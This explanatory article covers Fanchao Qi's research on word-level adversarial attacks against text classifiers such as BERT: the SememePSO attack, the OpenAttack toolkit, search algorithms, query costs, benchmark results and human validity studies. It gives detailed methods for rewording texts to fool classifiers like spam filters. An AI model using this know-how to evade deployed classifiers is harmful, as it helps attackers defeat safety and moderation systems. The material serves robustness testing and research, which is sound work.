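# Fanchao Qi's work on textual adversarial attacks and the OpenAttack toolkit

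## What word-level attacks are and what Fanchao Qi contributed

Fanchao Qi is a natural language processing researcher who co-wrote two works on textual adversarial attacks as a doctoral student at Tsinghua University in Beijing. These attacks make small changes to a text until a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, misclassifies it. The first work introduced SememePSO, an attack that replaces individual words with others of related meaning. The second is OpenAttack, an open-source toolkit that collects fifteen attacks, including SememePSO, and runs them against a model the user chooses.

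Researchers and engineers use these attacks mostly on their own models. A spam filter may do well on a standard test set but still let a message through once someone rewords a line, and an attack can find that rewording before a spammer does. Developers can also add the altered texts to the model's training data, which is called adversarial training.

### Adversarial examples

In *OpenAttack*, Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2020) define an attack on a victim model F (the model under attack) that correctly gives a text x its true label y, so that F(x) = y. The attack makes small changes to x to produce an altered text x̂. The altered text is an adversarial example if its true label is still y but the model now gives a different one, so that F(x̂) = ŷ, with ŷ ≠ y. The model has to classify the original text correctly, since otherwise a wrong answer on x̂ would not show what effect the change had.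 A "targeted" attack aims at one particular wrong label, while an "untargeted" attack accepts any wrong label. The two are the same when there are only two labels, as in sorting reviews into positive and negative.

*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2020), the SememePSO paper, gives an example in its appendix. A review calls a film "the best oliver stone flick" and continues, "Full of dread from the first moment to its dark ending." The victim model rated the review positive. SememePSO changed "best" to "bestest" and "Full" to "Ample" but kept "dread" and "dark", and the prediction flipped to negative. A human reader would still see praise, in slightly odd English. One plausible explanation is that the model had given "best" enough weight to outweigh the gloomy words, and gave "bestest" less.

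An attack program can check whether the prediction has changed with one query, that is, one request to the victim model for its output on one text. People have to judge whether the true label has survived. For example, another review in the same appendix opens by calling a film "One of the worst films of it's genre". A rival attack replaced "worst" with "biggest", and the victim model's prediction changed from negative to positive. The new opening no longer condemns the film, although the rest of the review still hints at disappointment, so it is doubtful whether this is an adversarial example. SememePSO replaced "worst" with "seediest", which keeps the insult. The program counts the rival attack's change as a success either way, so researchers also report validity, which is the share of successful adversarial examples to which people still give the original label.

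### Why text resists small changes

Much of the early work on adversarial attacks dealt with images, which are easier to attack. An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can shift each number by an amount too small to see without changing the picture's content or label. Words can't be changed by such small amounts, so a reader can notice every substitution. A single substitution can also change the true label, as in Zang and colleagues' example of replacing "she" with "he". Suppose the task is to judge whether "she is asleep" follows from a sentence about a sleeping woman. The substitution changes the correct answer from yes to no, so a model that changes its answer in the same way is still correct.

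Attacks differ in how much of the text they change. Character-level attacks swap, insert, delete or repeat letters, or replace them with similar-looking ones. Word-level attacks mostly replace words with others of the same or similar meaning, though some also add or delete words. Sentence-level attacks paraphrase the input, replace it with newly generated text or add a distracting sentence.

Zang and colleagues argue for word-level attacks. They say that character-level changes break the text's grammar and naturalness and are easy to defend against, while sentence-level attacks tend to produce text very different in form from the original, with no guarantee that the true label stays the same. Both criticisms are fair. Word-level attacks reduce the risk of changing the true label but don't remove it, as the change from "worst" to "biggest" shows, so much depends on which words an attack allows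 as substitutes.

The word "combinatorial" in the paper's title refers to the many ways word substitutions can be combined. If a sentence has ten words and each has three permitted substitutes, every position has four options, counting the original word, and there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible texts. These texts make up the search space. Zang and colleagues split every word-level attack into two steps. The first decides which substitutes to allow, which fixes the search space, and the second searches that space for a text that fools the victim model. A tester can then vary one step while holding the other fixed. SememePSO takes its substitutes from a dictionary of meaning units and searches with particle swarm optimization (PSO), in which many candidate texts move towards the best results found so far.

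### What the attacker can see

How an attack can search depends on what the victim model gives back. Zeng and colleagues sort attacks into four classes on this basis:

- Gradient-based attacks, also called white-box attacks, need full knowledge of the model. They compute how its output would respond to a tiny change in each part of the input and use that to choose the alteration. Most of them adapt methods from image recognition.
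- Score-based attacks need only the model's prediction scores, for example "82% positive, 18% negative". They can tell that a change has moved the model closer to an error even when the predicted label has not yet flipped.
- Decision-based attacks get the predicted label and nothing more.
- Blind attacks get nothing. They alter the text by a fixed recipe, such as replacing letters with look-alikes, without consulting the model.

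The last three classes make up the black-box attacks. SememePSO is a score-based, word-level attack, the most common kind in OpenAttack. Eight of the toolkit's fifteen attacks can use scores, four can use gradients, two are decision-based and two are blind (TextBugger is counted twice because it has both a gradient and a score version). Someone testing their own model can get the scores SememePSO needs, but an outsider could not run it directly against a service that returns only a label.

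### Sememes and HowNet

In linguistics, a sememe is the smallest unit of meaning, and word senses are made up of sememes. Sememes are not explicit in text, so linguists have to label them by hand. The best-known result is HowNet, a knowledge base that labels over 100,000 English and Chinese words with a fixed set of about 2,000 sememes. *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists 127,266 distinct words and 2,187 sememes for the Chinese part.

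HowNet labels each sense of a word separately. "Apple", for example, has four senses: the computer, the phone, the fruit and the tree. Qi, Xie and colleagues illustrate this with "husband" in their review of the field, *Sememe knowledge computation*. The sense of a married man has the sememes "human", "family", "male" and "spouse", while the sense of using something carefully, as in husbanding one's resources, has "economize". The sememes of a sense form a small tree. For the married man, "human" is the root, and named relations attach the other three sememes to it.

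Sememes give someone building a word-level attack a ready-made test of whether one word can replace another. If a sense of one word has the same sememes as a sense of the other, the two are probably close enough to swap. A word that had "female" where "husband" has "male" would fail the test, which is what an attacker who wants to preserve the true label needs. The test is looser than synonymy, since two words can have the same sememes without meaning exactly the same thing. This allows more substitutes but also risks changing the meaning.

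Qi's group worked with sememes before it turned to attacks. In 2018 Qi was first author of a paper on predicting sememes for words in languages that HowNet does not cover. *Modeling Semantic Compositionality with Sememe Knowledge* (2019), again with Qi as first author, used HowNet to model how the meaning of a phrase arises from the meanings of its words. Five of its seven authors were also on the seven-person team behind the SememePSO paper, including Chenghao Yang, who first proposed the attack. The 2019 paper lists earlier uses of HowNet, beginning with 2002 work on computing how similar two words are. Choosing substitutes is nearly the same problem. Attack researchers at the time solved it with synonym dictionaries or word embeddings (lists of numbers that place words from similar contexts near each other), but a group that knew HowNet well could use that instead. The group also had an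 interest in the outcome, as Qi and colleagues' review counts adversarial attacks among the applications of sememes, alongside language modelling and others.

### The models and datasets

Zang and colleagues attacked two models, BiLSTM and BERT, which in 2020 represented an older and a newer generation of text classifier. BiLSTM is a recurrent neural network that processes a text word by word in both directions, carrying information from one word to the next. BERT is a larger network that Google first trained on a large amount of unlabelled text and that users then adapt to a task with labelled examples.

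The inputs came from three public datasets:

- IMDB consists of full-length film reviews, each positive or negative. The Oliver Stone review is one of them.
- SST-2 has the same two labels but single sentences from film reviews, so an attack has far fewer words to work with. In one case SememePSO changed "lack of tension" to "dearth of tension", and the prediction went from negative to positive.
- SNLI pairs a premise with a hypothesis and asks whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither. Zang and colleagues altered only the hypothesis. One premise describes a bride and groom posing for a photographer while two boys watch, and the hypothesis reads "Two boys look on as a married couple get their pictures taken". With "stare" for "look" and "wedding" for "married", the prediction changed from entailment to contradiction.

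OpenAttack's own comparison of its fifteen attacks uses BERT and SST-2 again, so that pairing recurs in both works.

### Who did what, and when

According to a footnote in the SememePSO paper, Yang made the original proposal and Yuan Zang, the first author, developed the method, which combines a swarm search with a substitution rule. Qi, whose name is often attached to SememePSO, formalized the task, designed some of the experiments and wrote the paper. The two-step account of word-level attacks is therefore the part of the work that is most clearly his. Zang was an undergraduate at Tsinghua, according to the author notes to *Sememe knowledge computation*.

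Less is recorded about who did what on OpenAttack. The paper lists nine authors, starting with Guoyang Zeng and Qi, and a footnote marks those two as equal contributors but doesn't describe their roles. Zang is also an author. The senior authors, Zhiyuan Liu and Maosong Sun, are the same as on the SememePSO paper. Both belong to THUNLP, Tsinghua's natural language processing group, which Sun leads.

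The first preprint of the SememePSO paper appeared in October 2019, and the final version in July 2020 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main conference. The OpenAttack preprint followed in September 2020. The formal version of the toolkit paper appeared in the system demonstrations section of the 2021 ACL meeting, less than two years after the first SememePSO preprint.

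Qi was a doctoral student throughout. The same author notes list a bachelor's degree in electronic engineering from Tsinghua in 2017, followed by doctoral study in its computer science department, with natural language processing and computational semantics as his interests. His publications also began with semantics. On his author page in the ACL Anthology, the field's online archive of papers, sememe papers from 2018 and 2019 precede any work on attacks, and a run of papers on backdoors (behaviours planted in a model during training) begins in 2021. An online CV of unclear authorship, hello.cv's *Fanchao Qi*, lists him as running DeepLang AI, a start-up that grew out of THUNLP, since March 2022. The CV may be unreliable, since it also puts 2017 beside his doctorate, the year he finished his first degree according to the journal. He has continued to publish with Sun, and their 2026 papers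 are largely about detecting false or unsupported statements in the output of large language models.

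## Generating adversarial examples with sememes and a particle swarm

If a text has W replaceable words and each has T substitutes, a word-level attack can produce (T + 1)^W − 1 altered texts (subtracting one excludes the original). Sememes supply roughly eleven substitutes per word. With that many, a ten-word sentence has about 62 billion altered texts, compared with about a million if each word has three substitutes. No attacker can send 62 billion queries, so the search has to find a text that fools the model after trying a tiny fraction of these texts.

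A longer list of substitutes makes it more likely that an adversarial example exists, but it also increases the number of candidates to search. Zang and colleagues tested every combination of three substitute sources and three search methods.

### Choosing the substitutes

SememePSO replaces only content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs). A substitute must have the same part of speech as the original word, and one of its senses must have exactly the same sememes in HowNet as one of the original's senses. Substitutes can match any sense of the original word, not just the one used in the sentence.

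Zang and colleagues compared this rule with two others. One takes synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The other takes a word's eight nearest neighbours among word embeddings, drops any beyond a set distance and keeps the four that a language model ranks as most fitting. On SST-2, the sememe rule supplied an average of 10.97 substitutes per word, against 3.08 for synonyms and 3.27 for embeddings.

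Part of that gap comes from the settings, since the embedding rule supplies at most four substitutes. Zang and colleagues also tried a looser version that started from twenty neighbours and kept ten. Paired with a genetic search, it raised the success rate against BERT on SST-2 from 66.2% to 83.5%, closing about two thirds of the gap to SememePSO's 91.2%, but human judges found fewer of its examples valid.

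The paper illustrates the three rules with the word "pie" in "She breaks the pie dish and screams out that she is not handicapped." WordNet has no synonym for "pie". The embedding rule gives "tart", "pizza" and "cake", but also "shoemaker", presumably by way of "cobbler". The sememe rule gives 63 substitutes, including "cheese" and "ham", which the paper marks as appropriate. "Ham" and "pie" mean different things, but they share a label because HowNet's sememes are too coarse to separate one food from another.

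How much this matters depends on the task. Swapping one food for another in a film review rarely changes whether the reviewer liked the film, but in SNLI it can change the correct answer, because a woman who breaks a pie dish has not necessarily broken a ham dish.

### Moving the swarm

Particle swarm optimization was designed for continuous spaces, where a particle moves by adding its velocity to its position. Words can't be added like this, so Zang and colleagues use a discrete version in which velocity sets the chance that a word changes. Each particle is a complete text, and each of its words is either the original or a permitted substitute. A particle's score is the probability that the victim model assigns to the wrong label the attack targets.

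The search runs as follows:

1. Make 60 copies of the original and replace one word in each. Give every word in every copy a random velocity between −V_max and V_max.
2. Query the victim model for the score of each text, and stop if any text gets the target label. Otherwise record the best text each particle has reached and the best text the whole swarm has reached.
3. Update the velocity of every word.
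4. Let each particle move towards its own best text, and then towards the swarm's best.
5. Mutate some of the particles by replacing one more word, then return to step 2, for at most 20 rounds.

The velocity update for a single word is

v ← ωv + (1 − ω)[I(p, x) + I(g, x)]

where x is the particle's current word, p is the word in the same place in the particle's own best text, and g is the word there in the swarm's best text. As printed, I is +1 if the two words match and −1 if they differ. The inertia ω controls how much of the old velocity survives, and it falls as the search goes on:

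ω = (ω_max − ω_min)(T − t)/T + ω_min

Here t is the current round and T is now the maximum number of rounds, not the number of substitutes.

Movement has two stages. A particle first decides, with probability P_i, whether to move towards its own best text at all. If it does, each word changes to the one in that text with probability sigmoid(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). The particle then does the same for the swarm's best text with probability P_g. These probabilities shift over the search:

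P_i = P_max − (t/T)(P_max − P_min)

P_g = P_min + (t/T)(P_max − P_min)

Early on, particles mostly explore around their own best texts, and later they gather around the best text found by the whole swarm. The mutation probability is 1 − kE/D, where E is the number of words already changed and D is the length of the text. This makes a heavily altered text less likely to mutate again.

The recommended settings are k = 2 and, for both the inertia ω and the movement probabilities, an upper limit of 0.8 and a lower limit of 0.2. With these settings, a particle whose 20-word text has two words changed has an inertia of 0.6 × 15/20 + 0.2 = 0.65 in round 5 of 20. It moves towards its own best text with probability 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.65 and towards the swarm's best with probability 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.35. It mutates with probability 1 − 2 × 2/20 = 0.8.

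### A sign error in the velocity formula

Suppose that one word in this particle has velocity 0 and differs from the word in both best texts. The printed formula gives it a new velocity of 0.35 × (−2) = −0.7, so its probability of moving is sigmoid(−0.7), or about 0.33. A word that already matches both gets a velocity of +0.7 and a probability of about 0.67, but moving it changes nothing. The words that need to change are thus the least likely to change, which is the opposite of what a search meant to gather around good texts needs. The swarm still moves towards its best texts, but more slowly.

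Reversing the sign of I fixes this, and the differing word then changes with probability 0.67. TextAttack, another open-source attack toolkit, uses the reversed sign in its reimplementation of the search. Its comparison function returns −V_max for matching words and +V_max for different ones.

But the movement function in TextAttack starts from a "source" text and copies in words from a "target" text with the computed probability. A user pointed out on GitHub that the search passes the best text as the source and the particle as the target. In that order, a high probability makes the particle keep its own word, which cancels the effect of the reversed sign. A working version needs either the reversed sign with the particle as the source, or the printed sign with the best text as the source.

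The search can succeed even with weak movement because mutation produces much of the improvement. TextAttack's version tries every permitted substitute for every word, keeps the best one at each position, and then picks among these with probability proportional to how much they raise the score. With ten replaceable words and eleven substitutes each, one mutation can take 110 queries, and a round in which all 60 particles mutate can take 6,600.

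### Results against BiLSTM and BERT

Zang and colleagues attacked correctly classified test inputs of 10 to 100 words and counted an attack as failed if it changed more than 25% of the words. They compared SememePSO with two earlier attacks. One chose substitutes using word embeddings and ran a genetic search, which recombines and mutates a population of texts. The other used WordNet synonyms and a greedy search, which replaces words one at a time in order of importance. SememePSO had the highest success rate against both models on all three datasets. Against BERT, it reached 98.7% on IMDB, 91.2% on SST-2 and 78.9% on SNLI.

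The success rates for all nine combinations against BERT on SST-2, in per cent, were:

| Substitutes | Genetic | Greedy | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and language model | 66.2 | 56.2 | 74.4 |
| Synonyms | 78.4 | 64.6 | 80.9 |
| Sememes | 74.4 | 74.8 | 91.2 |

Synonyms with greedy search reach 64.6%. Switching only to sememes adds about 10 points, and switching only to PSO adds about 16. Which change helps more depends on the victim model, since against BiLSTM sememes add about 14 points and PSO adds about 6.

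The figure 74.4 appears twice in the table, almost certainly because of a copying error in one row of the paper's results. In the full results, embeddings with PSO and sememes with genetic search have identical success rates, to two decimal places, in all six combinations of model and dataset. But the appendix gives the two attacks different quality scores. On IMDB against BiLSTM, for example, embeddings with PSO changed 7.00% of the words and sememes with genetic search changed 5.30%.

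The problem is more likely to be in the sememe row. Zang and colleagues write that sememes consistently beat the other substitutes, but in the printed numbers for genetic search, sememes do worse than synonyms in three of the six cases, including the one in the table. The embedding row fits the paper's claims about PSO.

Until someone reruns these attacks, PSO's advantage over genetic search with sememe substitutes is uncertain, as is the advantage of sememes over other substitutes with genetic search. If the error is in the embedding row instead, the comparisons that use embeddings with PSO are in doubt. The error doesn't affect SememePSO's lead over the two baselines, or any comparison between the greedy and synonym results. The paper also reports that PSO beat genetic search across a range of population sizes and round limits, most clearly when both were small.

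SememePSO's examples also scored well on automatic measures of quality. Against BERT on SST-2, SememePSO changed 8.2% of the words, compared with 8.5% for the synonym baseline and 10.4% for the embedding baseline, and it introduced fewer grammatical errors than either.

SememePSO had a smaller advantage in transfer, which tests whether a text made to fool one model also fools another. BERT correctly classified 64.7% of its SST-2 examples made against BiLSTM, compared with 64.9% for the synonym baseline and 70.6% for the embedding baseline (lower is better for the attacker). On SNLI, SememePSO's examples transferred best from BiLSTM to BERT, but the synonym baseline's transferred better from BERT to BiLSTM.

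Adversarial training helped only a little. Zang and colleagues added 692 SememePSO examples to BiLSTM's SST-2 training data, enlarging it by a tenth, and retrained the model. SememePSO's success rate fell by 2.9 points, from 93.8% to 90.9%. When they used only examples they had checked by hand for validity, it fell by 4.3 points. Examples from the synonym baseline gave no protection against SememePSO. A model retrained on a few hundred SememePSO examples will probably remain vulnerable, although checking the examples first appears worthwhile.

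### Cheaper searches over the same substitutes

A new attack often changes both the substitute words and the search method, which makes it hard to tell which change improved the results. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) compared search methods while holding the search space fixed. They credit Zang and colleagues with making consistent comparisons too, but against few rival methods. They attacked BERT and an LSTM on two review datasets and SNLI, with substitutes from embeddings, HowNet or WordNet.

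PSO and beam search performed best. Beam search tries every single-word change to its current texts, keeps the best few (eight in this case) and repeats. PSO's success rate was on average only 1.2% higher than beam search's, and it needed 6.3 times as many queries. Yoo and colleagues left one outlier out of that ratio, which would otherwise have been 10.8. They recommend beam search for short texts, but for long ones they prefer a greedy search that ranks the words by importance once and then replaces them in that order.

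The search space made a much bigger difference. Against BERT on short film reviews, PSO succeeded 21.8% of the time with embedding substitutes, 65.4% with WordNet and 82.4% with HowNet. Within the HowNet space, plain greedy search reached 78.6%, genetic search 80.0% and beam search 81.2%. Only the fast ranking methods fell far behind, several to around 55%. The three spaces also had different filters for similarity of meaning, so the substitutes don't account for the whole difference. Yoo and colleagues note that a larger space also implies a looser definition of a valid adversarial example.

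The narrow gap between genetic search and PSO is further reason to doubt the 17-point gap in the 2020 table, although the data and filters differ. But Yoo and colleagues ran their attacks in TextAttack. If their version passed the texts in the order that the GitHub user described, their PSO moved more weakly than it should have, and the benchmark may understate how well PSO performs.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, avoided this problem by using the attack code that Zang and colleagues had released. They kept the sememe substitutes but replaced the swarm with a local search. The search starts from the original text and tries every one-word change, whether replacing an untouched word, restoring an original word or swapping one substitute for another. It makes the change that helps most, then repeats until the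 attack succeeds or no change helps.

Against BERT on SST-2, local search succeeded on 89.57% of inputs with an average of 344 queries, while PSO succeeded on 89.40% with 1,642. Success rates against BERT were also almost equal on SNLI, where local search used 233 queries and PSO used 2,151. PSO had the higher success rate in one of the six cases, BERT on IMDB, by 94.8% to 94.2%, and local search used only about a fifth fewer queries there. These runs also serve as an independent check on SememePSO. Liu and colleagues attacked every correctly classified test input in the permitted length range and averaged PSO's results over ten runs. Its success rates against BERT were two to four points lower than the published ones.

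Liu and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the score that local search reaches. It is the first such guarantee for this problem in general, and PSO has no comparable one. The bound is simplest when the score is submodular, meaning that each further substitution adds less the more substitutions the text already has. In that case, local search is certain to reach half the best possible score if at least one word has more than two substitutes. But scores in real attacks are seldom submodular, and Liu and colleagues found only one that was among the 300 inputs they tested. The general bound corrects for departures from submodularity, which can weaken it considerably. In the one SST-2 example they worked out in full, the bound was still close to 0.5, about the score needed to flip a two-way prediction.

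The saving in queries can be larger on long texts. *PARSE* (Zhan, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) searches groups of words in order of importance. With HowNet substitutes and long Yelp reviews, it fooled a convolutional network 96.8% of the time with 1,065 queries, while PSO reached 98.5% with 51,341. PSO therefore used about 48 times as many queries to gain 1.7 points. Someone testing their own model on a small sample may accept the extra queries, but an outsider who pays for each one probably would not.

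### Attacks that learn, and attacks that see only labels

In September 2020, members of the original team reported in *Learning to Attack* (Zang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) that SememePSO needed an average of more than 2,000 queries per adversarial example, which they called impractical for real attacks. Qi was one of the paper's three equal first contributors. They attributed the high query count to fixed search rules that learn nothing from earlier attempts, and proposed reinforcement learning instead.

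Their attack gives every word a probability of being replaced and every substitute a probability of being chosen, all equal at the start. It samples some replacements and queries the victim model after each one. The reward is the drop in the true label's probability, and choices that earn a high reward become more likely in the next attempt. When the victim model outputs only labels, the attack first trains on a stand-in model that gives scores, then applies what it has learned to the real target.

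The tests covered three large language models of the time (ALBERT, XLNet and RoBERTa) and two commercial sentiment services. The new attack had higher success rates and needed fewer queries than the baselines, including SememePSO with the same substitutes. But the learning is narrower than the title suggests. The version that uses scores learns probabilities for a single sentence and starts again with the next. Only the version for label-only targets applies what it learns from one text to another.

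*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) aims to reduce the number of queries. Its method still relies on scores, but it splits the text into spans to narrow down which words to replace and takes substitutes from WordNet or BERT. TextAttack now includes LEAP, a variant of the 2020 swarm that always takes the best available mutation and moves about one word at a time.

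Other recent attacks need only the predicted label. One is *PivotAttack* (2026), which places the SememePSO paper among the early score-based approaches. In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) observe that different label-only attacks succeed on different texts, so they search for a good sequence of three attacks out of seven. They do this using BERT and a set of film reviews, then apply the sequence unchanged to other models and datasets. If one attack fails, the next starts again from the original text. In their tests, the sequence did better than any single attack.

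## Running a robustness test with OpenAttack and reading the result

A test with OpenAttack takes only a short Python script. Zeng and colleagues give an eight-statement example that runs a genetic attack against BERT on SST-2 in four parallel processes. Interpreting the result is harder because the settings affect it strongly and the toolkit doesn't measure validity.

### Setting up and running the test

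The user first wraps the victim model in the toolkit's Victim module, which passes texts to the model and returns its output. The module has three functions, for gradients, prediction scores and the predicted label, and the user supplies only those the chosen attack needs. OpenAttack can therefore test a model built with any software, including one that isn't a neural network. Zeng and colleagues demonstrate this on a sentiment analyser from NLTK, a Python library for language processing. They divide the analyser's positive score by the sum of its positive and negative scores. The printed formula divides by zero when both scores are zero, which adding a small constant to each would prevent.

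The dataset can come from Hugging Face, a public collection of models and datasets, or from the user's own files. The user's own texts are usually the better choice, since a spam filter's weaknesses may not show up on film reviews. The DataManager module downloads whatever else the attack requires, such as word embeddings or WordNet.

The Attacker module contains the fifteen attacks, and two other modules support them. TextProcessor splits a text into words, labels names and reduces words to their base forms, while AttackAssist supplies look-alike characters and substitutes based on embeddings, synonyms or sememes. Misspellings, unusual word choices and rephrased sentences expose different weaknesses, so it makes sense to run at least one character-level, one word-level and one sentence-level attack.

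The user can also limit the number of queries per input. The AttackEval module then runs the attack, prints each original beside its altered version with the changed words in colour, and ends with a summary. It reports three kinds of metric:

- Effectiveness is the attack success rate.
- Quality covers the share of words changed, similarity of form, similarity of meaning, fluency and grammatical errors. Similarity of meaning compares numerical representations of the two texts, and fluency depends on how probable the text is under the language model GPT-2.
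- Efficiency is the average number of queries and the average running time per input.

All of these are automatic, so a tester still has to read a sample of the successful examples to judge validity.

The software is also ageing. Its code was last changed in July 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. The project began in February 2020, and RepositoryStats' *thunlp / OpenAttack* page dates from about five years later. That page also lists the last change as two years old and shows eight proposed changes still awaiting a decision. New users may need older versions of the libraries that OpenAttack depends on.

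### The comparison with TextAttack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a predecessor of OpenAttack, builds every attack from four parts: a goal, a set of constraints, a way of altering the text and a search method. A user can replace one part and keep the other three, which Yoo and colleagues needed to do to compare search methods. TextAttack had sixteen attacks at the time and also covered translation and summarization.

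Sentence-level attacks don't fit this structure well because a paraphrasing model writes a whole new sentence at once, so there is no series of small edits to search through. Zeng and colleagues therefore let each attack have its own structure and standardized only the components around it. As a result, they could include three sentence-level attacks that TextAttack lacked, along with three others. They list support for Chinese and parallel processing as the other main advantages over TextAttack at the time.

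Because of this freedom, two attacks in OpenAttack may differ in many ways at once, so it is harder than in TextAttack to find out why one beats the other. OpenAttack is more convenient for trying a wide range of attacks on one model.

### Reading the published results

Zeng and colleagues ran all fifteen attacks against BERT on 1,000 SST-2 sentences that it had classified correctly, with at most 500 queries per sentence. These are seven of the results:

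| Attack | Level | Success (%) | Similarity of meaning (1 = same) | Queries | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Word | 90 | 0.87 | 130.5 | 5.75 |
| BERT-ATTACK | Word | 87 | 0.86 | 51.9 | 2.38 |
| SememePSO | Word | 82 | 0.89 | 177.9 | 102.44 |
| PWWS | Word | 78 | 0.84 | 124.8 | 5.26 |
| SCPN | Sentence | 68 | 0.56 | 11.0 | 3.58 |
| DeepWordBug | Character | 46 | 0.73 | 22.0 | 0.97 |
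| Genetic | Word | 36 | 0.88 | 242.1 | 54.11 |

TextFooler replaces the most important words first, using embeddings to find substitutes. BERT-ATTACK takes its substitutes from BERT's predictions of which word fits the context. SCPN paraphrases the whole sentence, and DeepWordBug alters letters. PWWS is the synonym baseline in the SememePSO paper, and Genetic is the embedding baseline.

BERT's accuracy on the full test set was 90.31%. A success rate of 90% means that TextFooler would reduce it to about 9%.

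SememePSO's success rate is eight points lower than TextFooler's, and it takes 18 times as long. On one process, SememePSO takes about 28 hours to attack 1,000 inputs, while TextFooler takes just over an hour and a half. A second process nearly halves SememePSO's time. SememePSO makes only 36% more queries than TextFooler, so most of the extra time probably goes into the attack's own computation rather than waiting for the victim model. But its examples have fewer grammatical errors (2.9 on average, against 4.6) and are slightly closer in meaning to the original inputs.

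SCPN fooled BERT 68% of the time, but its similarity score was 0.56, so many of its paraphrases may no longer express the original opinion. GAN, which generates new text, fooled BERT 41% of the time with a similarity of only 0.26.

The paper's edit distance column is hard to use because it probably counts characters for some attacks and words for others. It gives 14.1 for TextFooler, which changed 11% of the words, but only 2.9 for SememePSO, which changed 14%. SST-2 sentences average 17 words, so SememePSO replaced two or three words per sentence. If its 2.9 counted characters, each replacement would have changed about one letter.

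### How settings change the ranking

Three papers report success rates for some of the same attacks against BERT on SST-2, in per cent:

| Attack | Zang and colleagues | OpenAttack | TextAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SememePSO | 91.2 | 82 | 91.3 |
| PWWS | 64.6 | 78 | – |
| Genetic | 66.2 | 36 | 46.5 |
| TextFooler | – | 90 | 94.8 |
| BAE | – | 77 | 66.6 |
| DeepWordBug | – | 46 | 81.3 |

The query limit probably explains much of the drop for SememePSO and Genetic in OpenAttack. Both score 60 texts per round, which uses up 500 queries in about eight of the 20 rounds, not counting the queries used to choose mutations. Many of SememePSO's successes under this limit must come from its first few rounds, before the swarm has had much chance to gather around good texts.

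PWWS needs few queries, and its success rate went up. Zeng and colleagues did not apply Zang and colleagues' 25% limit on changed words. PWWS changed an average of 20% of the words in Zeng's test, compared with 8.5% in Zang's earlier one. SememePSO's lead over PWWS shrank from 27 points to 4.

Implementations of the same attack also differ. Morris and colleagues expected a lower success rate for their genetic attack because they used a version with stricter language constraints. They also merged the three lists of sememe substitutes that Zang and colleagues had made for separate datasets, which gave SememePSO more candidate words.

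BAE, which replaces and inserts words that BERT predicts, beats DeepWordBug by 31 points in OpenAttack but loses to it by 15 in TextAttack. A single setting can also make a large difference to DeepWordBug's results. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) raised DeepWordBug's "power" setting from 5 to 25 on a dataset of sensitive emails. The success rate rose from 22.9% to 79.9%, while the average number of queries stayed at about 26.

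A low success rate may therefore mean that the model is robust, or only that the attack ran out of queries or had restrictive settings. Someone comparing two models should use the same attack, settings and inputs for both, and report all of them.

Even then, one attack tests only one kind of weakness. In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) criticize earlier practice on this point and name the SememePSO paper as an example. They belong to the same Tsinghua group as Qi, who is not a coauthor. Their toolkit, RobTest, tests eight kinds of change, from typos to altered syntax, at several levels of severity.

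RobTest also separates average performance from worst-case performance, which is the one an attack's success rate reflects. In one test, a RoBERTa model classified 95.3% of the original texts correctly. When the toolkit used fixed rules to make many lightly altered versions of each text, the model got 90.1% of them right on average, but it got every version right for only 35.5% of the texts. The worst case matters more for a spam filter, since a spammer can keep trying, while the average is closer to what users of a tool that sorts customer reviews will experience.

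### Whether the label survives

Zang and colleagues tested validity on SST-2 by taking 200 successful examples from each attack and asking three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing service, to label each one positive or negative. The majority label matched the original for 72.0% of SememePSO's examples against BERT, compared with 74.5% for the embedding baseline and 66.5% for the synonym baseline. Neither baseline's difference from SememePSO was statistically significant, but with 200 texts per attack, the gap would have had to be about seven points or more to reach significance.

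Workers gave unaltered sentences the expected label only 90.0% of the time, so some of the apparent failures come from ambiguous sentences or careless answers. They still gave the expected label significantly less often to sentences altered by each of the three attacks.

Multiplying an attack's success rate by its validity rate gives a rough estimate of how often it produces a real adversarial example. For SememePSO, 91.2% × 72.0% is about 66%, still higher than the embedding baseline's 49% and the synonym baseline's 43%. For the looser version of the embedding attack, 83.5% × 56.5% is only 47%, so the extra substitutes raised the success rate without producing more valid examples.

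Later human studies were less favourable. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues found that the changes made by two synonym attacks often altered the meaning, and that 38% introduced grammatical errors. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy ran a much larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), which asked 378 people about more than 3,000 film and service reviews, some altered by one of nine word-level attacks from TextAttack. Participants gave the expected label to 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts. For texts altered by SememePSO, which the study calls PSO, the figure was 63.5%.

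The study used altered texts with up to 40% of their words changed, while Zang and colleagues allowed at most 25%, so the 63.5% and 72.0% aren't directly comparable. But Dyrmishi and colleagues found no link between the share of words changed and validity across all nine attacks, so the higher limit may not explain the difference. Zang and colleagues also took a majority vote of three workers, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes.

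Participants thought that a computer had altered 68.5% of SememePSO's texts, the highest share for any of the nine attacks, compared with 21.43% of the original texts. Heavily altered texts aroused more suspicion. The two genetic attacks had an advantage on this measure because they could change at most 20% of the words.

TextFooler had no such limit and still did better than SememePSO, with 85.9% validity and 61.5% suspicion. In OpenAttack's results, SememePSO had a slightly higher automatic similarity score, 0.89 to TextFooler's 0.87. The implementations and datasets differ, but a tester shouldn't use a similarity score in place of human judgement. TextFooler looks like the better choice for a first word-level test because it is faster, more successful under a query limit and apparently more often valid.

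How many examples count as valid also depends on how validity is defined. In the RobTest paper, Chen and colleagues report that annotators accepted only 20.0% of examples from an attack of the same kind as SememePSO. Their test appears to be stricter than the one Zang and colleagues used, since examples that keep the label but change the meaning also fail it.

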